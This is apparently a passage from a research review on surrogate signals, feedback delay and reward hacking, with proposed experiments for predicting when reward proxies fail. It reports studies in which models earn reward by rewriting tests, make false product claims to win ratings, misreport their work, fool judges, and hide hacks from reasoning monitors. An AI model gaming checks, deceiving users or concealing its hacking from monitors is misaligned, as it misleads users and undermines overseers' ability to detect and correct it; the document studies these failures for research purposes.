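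A valid surrogate can remove much of the performance loss that delay causes. Mann and colleagues measured regret, the total shortfall compared with the best possible predictor. Without a surrogate, regret can grow with the product of the delay and the number of items, because every new item starts a new wait. A valid surrogate reduces this to growth with their sum. For a delay of 100 rounds and 1,000 items, the product is 100,000 and the sum is 1,100, though regret also depends on other factors.

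They also tested the idea on data from a real marketplace, where the outcome took seven days to observe and the surrogate signal took two. When new items appeared every day, methods that used the surrogate did much better than one that waited for outcomes. When the catalogue was stable, the method that waited beat the simplest surrogate method, because the validity condition did not quite hold. A version that corrected the surrogate's predictions as outcomes arrived did well in both cases. The delay was seven days in both cases, so how much it hurt performance depended on how fast the catalogue changed.

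### Engagement and what users value

A quick signal can fail even when the outcome it stands for is not delayed. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items per visit. The user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, with an average value of zero. Engagement is the probability that the user picks either item.

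Showing a user two popular items gives an engagement rate of 84 per cent. Swapping one for a niche item lowers the rate to 76 per cent among users who dislike niche items. If niche fans are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items, so it never finds out who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and returns to two popular items once a user's choices suggest they aren't a niche fan.

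| Weight on each visit, relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the current visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

If one user in 100 is a niche fan, each fan values niche items at 99 points. Serving the fans adds about one point per visit, averaged over all users, to the 1.86 points from two popular items. Engagement barely changes, because it counts a pick worth 99 points the same as a pick worth 1. Reward models trained on comparisons had the same weakness in the Pell Grant example.

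Users in this model get the value as soon as they choose, so delay does not cause the loss. Giving more weight to the future does not help if the platform is optimizing the wrong quantity. A platform that values future engagement almost as much as present engagement still shows only popular items, even though switching would barely reduce its engagement. The size of the loss depends on the assumption that a few users value niche items very highly, but simulations with other distributions of value also showed significant losses.

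Field evidence from Twitter supports the same conclusion. In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

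The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets, although earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked timeline increased time spent on the site. Users gave their opinions in the same session, so a better signal than engagement was available within minutes.

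Milli and colleagues compared an engagement-based timeline with a chronological one, so their results don't show whether stronger optimization for engagement would have been worse for users. Stated preferences are also only a proxy for what is good for users. A timeline built from the tweets that users said they valued most contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with users' existing views.

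### Sixty days of podcast listening

Spotify tested a new target for its podcast recommender, which used to choose the show that a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, multiplied that probability by the number of days the user was expected to listen to the show over the next 60 days if they tried it. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of trying show A and would listen on two days in total, which gives an expected 0.2 days of listening. If the user has a 6 per cent chance of trying show B but would listen on seven days, the expected value is 0.42 days. The new system would therefore recommend B, whereas the old one would have recommended A.

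In a one-week test in 12 markets, Spotify compared a system optimized for first listens with one optimized for a longer-term outcome. Each user received one recommendation on the app's home screen, and Spotify tracked their listening for 60 days. The choice of system affected the recommendation for 63 per cent of users. Among them, optimizing for the longer-term outcome increased time spent on the recommended show by 81 per cent and days of listening by 32 per cent, although fewer people tried the show.

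A second, nine-week test reordered a whole row of recommendations. In the eighth week, users of the new system spent 1.7 per cent more time on podcasts overall. The benefit took weeks to build up, so an early measurement would have underestimated it.

The new system still uses a surrogate. Spotify assumes that how people found a show doesn't affect how often they return once they have tried it, which lets it learn from people who found the show by searching. When Maystre and colleagues checked this assumption, the predictions were almost perfectly calibrated for people who had come through the home screen. The assumption is also weaker than the ebook shop's. Spotify estimates return visits separately for each show, so a show with a gripping first episode but weak later ones would get a low score once enough data existed. The target is still a form of engagement, and neither test measured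 whether listeners thought the podcasts had been worth their time.

A new show has no 60-day listening record, so *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options while learning how good each one is. The bandit updates its estimate of the show's 60-day total every day, using patterns from older shows. With enough listeners, eight days of activity explained half the variation in how much listening shows eventually attracted, and a month explained 95 per cent.

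They compared four versions in a simulation with real listening records, 200 shows and 180 days of decisions:

| What the algorithm learned from | When it learned it | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| The full 60-day record | Immediately, which is impossible in practice | Best |
| The full 60-day record | After 60 days | Poor for 60 days, then improved |
| Whether the listener returned on the second day | The next day | Good for about a month, then levelled off |
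| All activity so far | Every day | Close to the best |

This simulation comes closest to separating the effect of delay from that of signal quality. The top two rows use the same information and differ only in when it arrives, so the gap between them is the effect of delay. McDonald and colleagues point out that the gap between the top row and the second-day signal comes from the signal's poor match with the outcome. Delay set the algorithm back two months, while the poor signal led it to settle permanently on the wrong shows.

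Delay can also do lasting harm if the options change quickly enough. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the work, simulated a library of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. Each show left after 60 days, just as its first complete results arrived. Waiting for the full record did no better than using the second-day signal, and the method that used all activity observed so far had less than half the regret of either.

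Their theory leads to the same conclusion. The upper limit on regret is multiplied by e^(−V), where V is the information that early activity adds about a show's long-run value. A V of 0.7 cuts the limit by about half. If early activity adds no information, delay adds a term to the average regret that is proportional to the delay divided by the length of the run. For a 60-day delay and a fixed set of shows, that term is a third as large over 540 days as over 180.

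Spotify then tested the method on real users. The control system learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, while the new system also learned from more recent listeners. With the new system, each recommendation of a newly released show led to over 50 per cent more listening time in the following 60 days. Across all shows, the increase was over 10 per cent. Both systems had the same 60-day target and differed only in their use of early data, so delay alone can't explain the gain.

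### Whether delay or the signal predicted the loss

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked back at 1,098 test groups from 200 Netflix experiments. They used 14 days of data to predict each change's effect on day 63, and the statistical conclusions matched those from direct measurement about 95 per cent of the time.

The surrogate was less good at identifying successful changes, finding between 65 and 79 per cent of those that the 63-day results would have favoured launching. These figures are compatible because most changes presumably did little. If one change in ten deserves a launch and the surrogate misses 30 per cent of those, the misses affect only 3 per cent of all decisions. Missing an improvement is also less serious than adopting a harmful change.

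Netflix's surrogate was an earlier measurement of the same outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on current industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate" and describes it as the simplest method practitioners use to estimate long-run effects. Some practitioners multiply the early effect by a conversion factor. An autosurrogate can still mislead if, for instance, a feature attracts people for two weeks because it is new and then starts to annoy them.

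| Setting | Time until the outcome | Quick signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of popular and niche items | None | Whether the user picks anything | Up to 35% less value than under the alternative policy |
| Twitter | Minutes | Predicted engagement | Users did not prefer the political tweets chosen |
| Spotify, home screen | 60 days | First listen | 45% less listening time than with the longer target |
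| Spotify, simulation | 60 days | Return on the second day | Stopped improving |
| Spotify, simulation | 60 days | All activity so far | Close to learning the outcome immediately |
| Netflix | 63 days | The same measure after 14 days | About 95% of conclusions agreed |

In these cases, longer delays did not go with worse results. The two settings with little or no delay had poor signals, the setting with the longest delay had a good signal, and results at 60 days depended on which signal the algorithm used. The results are in different units, so a correlation across settings would be unreliable. The Spotify comparisons avoid this problem because they all used the same outcome and delay.

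Delay could still be a rough guide to the quality of a signal. Eight days of listening predict a ten-day total better than a 60-day one, so if developers always use the first week's data, tasks with slower outcomes will tend to have worse surrogates. A developer with old records has a better and more direct guide, which is to measure how well the signal predicted past outcomes. However, the ebook example shows that this relationship can change once an algorithm starts to optimize the signal.

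### Chatbots rated before and after the consequences

The same question arises when people rate an assistant's advice before acting on it. Their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the assistant's words shape that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such ratings teaches a model to raise expectations instead of giving good advice. As a remedy, it proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator sees a simulated consequence before giving feedback.

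The three advice tasks were shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses. In each, a user chose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot could see the features, but the user had to ask about them. Some features were unspecified, so the honest answer was sometimes that the chatbot didn't know.

The user's true utility was 0 if they chose nothing and −1 if they chose an option that lacked the feature they needed. If they chose a suitable option, their utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. For example, a shopper who needs 8K resolution and pays $1,800 when the cheapest 8K television costs $1,500 gets a utility of 0.83.

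Liang and colleagues trained two models as assistants, using PPO or DPO. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, played the users, simulated what happened after their choices and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons per task for training and 1,000 for validation. Under immediate feedback, the simulated user judged the service right after deciding. Under hindsight feedback, a user who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement before judging the service.

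These are the shopping results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose throughout training while utility fell, which is overoptimization. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. In one example, the model trained with immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it. Immediate feedback also raised ratings and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight improved utility.

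An immediate rating violates the validity condition for a surrogate because the chatbot's claims affect the rating by changing what the user believes about the television, without changing the television itself. The simulated consequences don't depend on those claims, so distorting the claims doesn't increase the model's reward. The simulations don't have to be very accurate, either. When the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model simulated the consequences, the PPO version still reached a utility of 0.12.

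Training on the shopping task also affected results on unrelated tests. On a group of tests for made-up information, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.44 before the training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Two hundred people then tried the shopping assistants, 20 in each of ten scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot through a menu of fixed questions, and decided whether to buy. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. After deciding, all participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

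| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. For the model trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

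This is strong evidence that a rating given too early can lead to overoptimization, but it doesn't show that longer delays are worse, because participants learned the outcome moments after their first rating. The two kinds of feedback differed in the information available to the evaluator. The feature lists were available from the start, so a program could have caught the false claims immediately. The purchases were also imaginary, and each shopper had only one main requirement. The consequences of real advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate.

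Liang and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason why the length of the delay could matter. If an evaluator sees only the first N steps of the consequences, the unseen remainder can distort a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (range of rewards per step) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards span one point, the limit is 9 points when N is zero, 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.02 when N is 60. The more a decision's value depends on distant consequences, the further ahead the evaluator has to see. But this is a worst-case limit. If the early consequences predict the later ones well, seeing only a few steps may be enough.

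### Forecasting questions with known answers

Forecasting combines long delays with a reward based on the real outcome. A question asked on 1 March about whether an event will happen by 1 June takes three months to resolve. But from 2 June, a developer can train a model on it without any delay, as long as the model has no information from after 1 March.

Turtel and colleagues used such questions in two papers from 2025. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, models made pairs of forecasts, and DPO trained them to prefer the forecast closer to the actual outcome. Two 14-billion-parameter models became 7 to 10 per cent more accurate than both the originals and versions trained on randomized outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model of the same size trained on questions from a prediction market. It was at least as accurate as OpenAI's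 much larger o1, and better calibrated.

A single outcome is a noisy reward, since an event with a 70 per cent chance still fails to happen 30 per cent of the time. But if the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the model still minimises its expected penalty by giving the true probability, however long the question took to resolve. For this event, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70 per cent, 0.25 for 50 per cent and 0.30 for 100 per cent.

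The reward can still be misleading if a search tool returns an article from after the event, because the model can copy the answer. Training only on resolved questions can also introduce bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it has already happened, so training on such questions could teach a model to expect too much change too soon. A longer delay makes this bias worse, but developers can avoid it by including only questions whose deadlines have passed.

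A forecast normally doesn't affect the event it predicts, so one recorded outcome can score any number of new forecasts. Advice can affect the outcome, so a new recommendation needs a new outcome or a prediction of one. For example, what happened to a customer who bought one television doesn't show what would have happened if a chatbot had recommended another. Two tasks can therefore have the same 90-day delay, but a developer has to wait or use a surrogate only when past outcomes can't score new answers.

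### What delay predicts when the signal is the same

For a given signal, a longer delay slows learning. The Spotify simulation showed this most clearly. The resulting loss was temporary there because the set of shows stayed the same, but it can continue indefinitely if the options change faster than their outcomes arrive.

Delay also predicts how long a bad surrogate can go unnoticed. Suppose the ebook shop sells 1,000 books a day and its new algorithm lowers the finishing rate from 30 to 22 per cent, so 80 fewer customers a day finish their book. If the shop learns the outcome after seven days, the change has affected 560 customers before the first results arrive. If it takes 90 days, the number is 7,200, about 13 times as many, even though the surrogate is equally misleading in both cases.

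Resolution delay therefore predicts slow learning and late discovery better than it predicts whether a model will exploit its reward. For language models, this conclusion is partly an inference from recommender systems, because neither RLHS nor the forecasting experiments compared the same feedback at different delays.

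## How the indices could be tested properly

No published study appears to have measured rater agreement, checking cost and resolution delay across many tasks and then compared all three with what training did. One may exist under other terms, because the research is spread over several fields. The broadest review, by Gupta and Joshi, mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences. It also compares only the direction of effects, since its 58 studies used different models, budgets and standards of truth. Pooling existing results therefore won't settle the question. Three kinds of new experiment could each settle part of it:

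| Design | One observation | Main outcome | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, with the indices fixed in advance | A task | Damage, and KL divergence at the peak | Difficulty |
| One task, with each property varied separately | A training run | Gap between proxy and gold reward | The verifier's J before training |
| Paired runs that differ only in the reward | A pair of runs | Damage | An audit of the untrained model's answers |

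### Many tasks, with the indices fixed in advance

Researchers would choose the tasks, measure the three indices on each, and publish the numbers and the order in which they expect the tasks to fail. They would then train the same model on every task, with the same algorithm, number of examples and budget for building the reward, and compare the predicted order with the actual one.

Publishing the forecast first matters because the indices have many chances to succeed by luck. Three indices and four outcomes (the proxy-gold gap, the KL divergence at the peak, exposure, and damage) give 12 correlations. If all the indices were useless and the correlations were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one passing a 5 per cent significance test.

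The analysis should control for how long the task takes a person and how often the untrained model succeeds, since either could explain a correlation. Including easy and hard examples of each kind of work and adjusting for difficulty afterwards would be better than matching tasks on difficulty, because an easier version of a task may also be quicker to check. Researchers should also repeat the whole study with a second model family.

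Measuring the gold reward is the hardest part, because the tasks that are expensive to check in training are also expensive to check afterwards. With 90 tasks, 100 answers at each of five points in training, and one $86 review per answer, the reviews would cost $3.9 million. Unreliable reviews would also distort the result. If the reviewers' J is 0.7 on one task and 0.3 on another, a real gain of 10 points would be measured as 7 points on the first and 3 on the second. Agreement would then seem to predict how much the model improves, even though it improved equally on both tasks. Researchers can correct for this by estimating J on answers of known quality and dividing the measured gain by J.

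An easier option is to use tasks that have an exact check and keep that check out of training. For example, people could rate programs without running them, while the researchers reserve a large test suite for measuring the outcome. Researchers could study delay in the same way, using forecasting questions that have already resolved.

This design could show that an index predicts failure, which is all a developer needs to decide where to be careful, but not that improving the index would reduce failures. Even if tasks with low agreement fail more often, rewriting the raters' instructions might raise agreement without making the reward harder to exploit.

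### How many tasks it takes

A standard approximation for the number of tasks needed to detect a rank correlation ρ is

n = 3 + 1.06 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh ρ)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of detecting a correlation where none exists at 5 per cent, the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, and the 1.06 adjusts for the use of ranks. For a correlation of 0.3, artanh ρ is 0.31 and n is 90 tasks. Each control variable, such as difficulty, requires roughly one more task.

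That figure assumes that researchers know each task's outcome exactly. In practice, two runs on the same task with different random seeds will end differently, and this noise weakens the correlation. If seeds cause as much variation as the tasks themselves, the numbers are:

| Seeds per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 183 |
| 3 | 121 | 363 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 91 | 9,100 |

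Extra seeds make each task's result more precise, but they can't substitute for more tasks. A hundred seeds on five tasks would take 500 runs and still give only five points to rank. With five points, only a perfect ordering is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. An index with a true correlation of 0.3 would produce a perfect ordering about 2 per cent of the time.

Treating the 500 runs as independent would be worse. A correlation of 0.09 is significant with 500 independent observations, but five tasks placed in random order have a rank correlation of at least 0.1, positive or negative, 95 per cent of the time. A useless index would therefore almost always appear to work if results differed little between seeds.

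Similar tasks cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the 90 tasks include ten from each of nine occupations, and occupation explains half of the variation in both the index and the outcome. The tasks then carry about as much information as 28 unrelated ones (90 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5). A benchmark with a few tasks from each of many occupations is more useful here than one with many tasks from a few.

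### One task, with each property varied separately

To find out why an index works, researchers need to change one property while keeping the task the same. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) provides a suitable task. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7. It can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that tests it, so it can earn the proxy reward by doing the arithmetic or by rewriting the test. A separate program checks the arithmetic exactly, using very little compute, and its result is never used in training.

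Researchers could replace the test file with a reward model trained on simulated raters, then switch four properties on or off:

- **Random disagreement:** each rater makes independent mistakes.
- **Shared bias:** all raters accept wrong answers that have a certain feature.
- **Checking cost:** the budget pays for many exact checks to correct the reward model, or for few.
- **Delay:** those corrections arrive at once, or 100 training steps later.

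Running each of the 16 combinations with five seeds would take 80 runs. Each property would be on in 40 runs and off in the other 40, so every run would help to estimate every effect. Comparing the two sets of 40 would detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations 80 per cent of the time. The runs would also show whether properties interact, for instance whether delay matters more when raters share a bias.

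The most informative comparison is between random and shared errors at the same rate. If 15 per cent of verdicts are wrong at the start, two raters agree 74.5 per cent of the time when their errors are random and 100 per cent of the time when they share them. Rater agreement therefore predicts more trouble with random errors, but the experiments with injected errors suggest more trouble with shared ones. J is the same in both cases if the false-positive and false-negative rates also match.

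The task, the difficulty and the amount of data are the same in every run, so only the choice of model remains to be controlled. The choice matters because only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat, and a run with a model that never finds the exploit provides no evidence about the four properties.

Researchers can make the exploit easier to find by first fine-tuning the model on examples that include cheating. Khalifa and colleagues did this with 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent showed cheating. The three models they tested generally began to cheat later when the share was 5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 per cent of the time at every share, so the share affected when it failed but not how badly. How easily a model can find an exploit could therefore be a fifth property in the experiment.

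A factorial experiment shows what causes what, but only under the researchers' assumptions about how people respond to cost and delay. A real developer facing expensive checks might hire fewer experts, use a cheaper grader or abandon the task. The delay is also artificial, because its effect depends on how much the model changes in those 100 steps. Since the researchers choose the shared bias, the experiment can't show whether real raters share more biases on expensive tasks.

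### Paired runs that differ only in the reward

Researchers can measure damage directly by comparing pairs of runs that share a model, prompts, seed and length. Zhang's preregistered comparison of leaky and stricter tests is the best existing example.

It also shows how hard it is to change only the strictness of the tests. Zhang notes that the two test suites had no tests in common on 313 of the 378 problems in the dataset. The stricter suite was therefore more thorough but also checked different things, so it could miss errors that the original tests caught. A cleaner comparison would use a stricter suite that includes every test in the original.

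Researchers should state the damage as a share of the better run's improvement. If the better reward raises accuracy by 20 points and the proxy raises it by 15, the damage is 25 per cent. They should also decide beforehand what share they would accept as harmless, because a fixed margin of one or two points can hide the loss of most of a small gain.

A single pair of runs, one trained on the flawed reward and the other on a better one, can prove that the flawed reward did harm on one task. Testing an index takes pairs on many tasks, which doubles the number of runs and requires a better reward for each task. Researchers may not be able to afford a better reward for tasks that are expensive to check, so the study will tend to include only tasks that are easier to check. Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.3 with damage across all tasks, but varies only half as much among the tasks in the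 study. The correlation within the study drops to about 0.16, and detecting it takes about 340 tasks instead of 90. Hiding an exact check from the proxy run helps here as well, because the other run can use that check as its reward.

The baseline in this design should be an audit that samples answers from the untrained model and counts the wrong ones that earn reward. An index would be worth using if it predicted damage from training better than the audit did, or nearly as well for much less money.

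### Choosing an outcome that can register the failure

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same runs depending on which outcomes they measure. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives examples from robot control, where a flawed verifier chooses among N possible actions. On one task, putting down a banana, the robot succeeded on every attempt, but the share of attempts that broke a safety constraint rose from 40 per cent at N = 5 to 80 per cent at N = 50. A study that measured only task completion would have missed this increase.

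The KL divergence at the peak can be equally hard to determine. Completion on a soda can task was 50 per cent at N = 5 and 10 per cent at N = 75, while safe completion on a group of safety tasks was 82 per cent at N = 30 and 70 per cent at N = 75. The peaks probably come at different points, though the verifier errors also differed. On a third task, placing a frying pan, the predicted reward kept rising while the robot almost never succeeded, so there was no early improvement and no meaningful peak. Other runs will end before gold reward has peaked. Excluding them would discard the safest tasks, so the analysis should record their peak as "later than the end of the run".

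The robot study also reports some tasks because they showed more hacking. That is a reasonable way to show that hacking happens, but researchers testing an index have to choose tasks without looking at the results.

### When the gold reward is wrong

A gold judge is usually a stronger model, and the model in training may learn to fool it too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies hacked every proxy judge that gave a verdict without reasoning. When the proxy judges reasoned first, the policy's answers fooled both them and the gold judge. Both judges' scores rose, so the run would count as a success by the usual definition. The policy's answers also went on to win 89.6 per cent of comparisons in the creative writing part of a public benchmark that uses a model as its judge.

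Errors by the gold judge could favour an index or count against it. If gold judges are easier to fool on tasks where people disagree, those tasks will look safer than they are. To guard against this, researchers can give the gold judge some answers known to be bad, including ones that copy the trained model's style. They can also keep a different kind of check, such as a few careful human reviews, that has no influence on training or on the choice of when to stop.

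### Hacking that nobody detects

Studies often count reward hacking by looking for it in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which this method would have given the wrong answer. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

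If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,260, the model would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 800 at the end. A monitor that caught exactly the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10 per cent fall in hacking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention a smaller share of its hacks.

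Models can also misreport their work without such pressure. The post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a false report often contains no plan to deceive. A typical line states only that the model will now summarize its work.

Reading only the final product can also miss cheating. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents do machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts, and two language models judge whether the agents cheated. On one task, both judges found cheating in the same 41 runs. In all 41, the evidence was in the sequence of the agent's actions and not directly visible in its code.

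If reviewers miss more hacking on tasks that are harder to check, they can reverse the ranking of tasks by hacking rate. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of runs on an easy task and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those runs. The reported rate is 9 per cent. If it cheats in 20 per cent of runs on a hard task and they catch 40 per cent, the reported rate is 8 per cent. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting known hacks among the runs. They can't rely on the verifier's scores for this, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* establishes limits on how well anyone can detect or identify hacking from those scores alone.

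### Verifiers that change during training

A verifier's error rate may change during training even if the verifier stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Its average error rate therefore depends on which problems the model has learned to solve.

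The accuracy of the reward can change quickly when the reward comes from the model itself. In one reviewed run, an answer was rewarded if it matched the model's own most common answer. About 80 per cent of the rewards were correct at first, but only 48 per cent were correct about 260 steps later, while the average reward kept rising. An index measured at the start could be accurate then and still give a bad forecast. Repeating the measurement at several points in the run would address this. If the index forecasts well only when researchers update it, it is more useful for monitoring a run than for planning one.

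### What to report, and what to add

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would prevent several of these mistakes. It asks researchers to report:

- the verifier's exact version and settings, and separately the grader used for evaluation
- both error rates, or J with its uncertainty, on the model's own answers at the start and end of training
- the structure of the errors, with false positives and false negatives tested separately, and the results of deliberate attacks on any verifier that is itself a model
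- the true reward alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final version of the model
- results for several seeds and more than one model family, with breakdowns by problem and category
- comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone

The protocol is meant to make studies of verifiers comparable, so it has no entry for rater agreement, checking effort or delay. It also has no entry for KL divergence or for a forecast made before training. Adding these would take little work, and each new training study would then supply a few data points for the correlation across tasks.

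An index also needs information about the verifier's errors that none of the three measures contains. The first addition should be the structure of those errors, especially whether a single trick gets wrong answers accepted on many questions. Developers can test for this before training by adding a suspicious feature, such as a stock phrase, to a few hundred answers already known to be wrong and counting how many the verifier now accepts. Experts don't need to review the answers again, because adding the phrase doesn't make a wrong answer right.

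Existing results suggest that such a test can reveal large differences between verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic openings led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The test covers only the tricks someone thinks to try, so it would work best with an attacker model searching for more.

The indices should also include the exploit's reachability, meaning how likely the model is to produce it during training. This depends on the model as well as the task, as the eight models in Countdown-Code show, so developers would have to measure it again for each model. Sampling gives only a rough estimate. If an exploit is absent from 10,240 sampled answers, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a run that generates 128,000 answers, as in the arithmetic experiments,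 would produce the exploit about 38 times even if training had no effect on its frequency.

A short trial run would be more informative because it would show whether training makes the behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training cause a trait to spread. If the method works for exploits, it could help distinguish a trick that the reward favours from one that spreads for other reasons. Conditional advantage can be measured without a trial run, but it depends on an exact check, which the hardest tasks lack.
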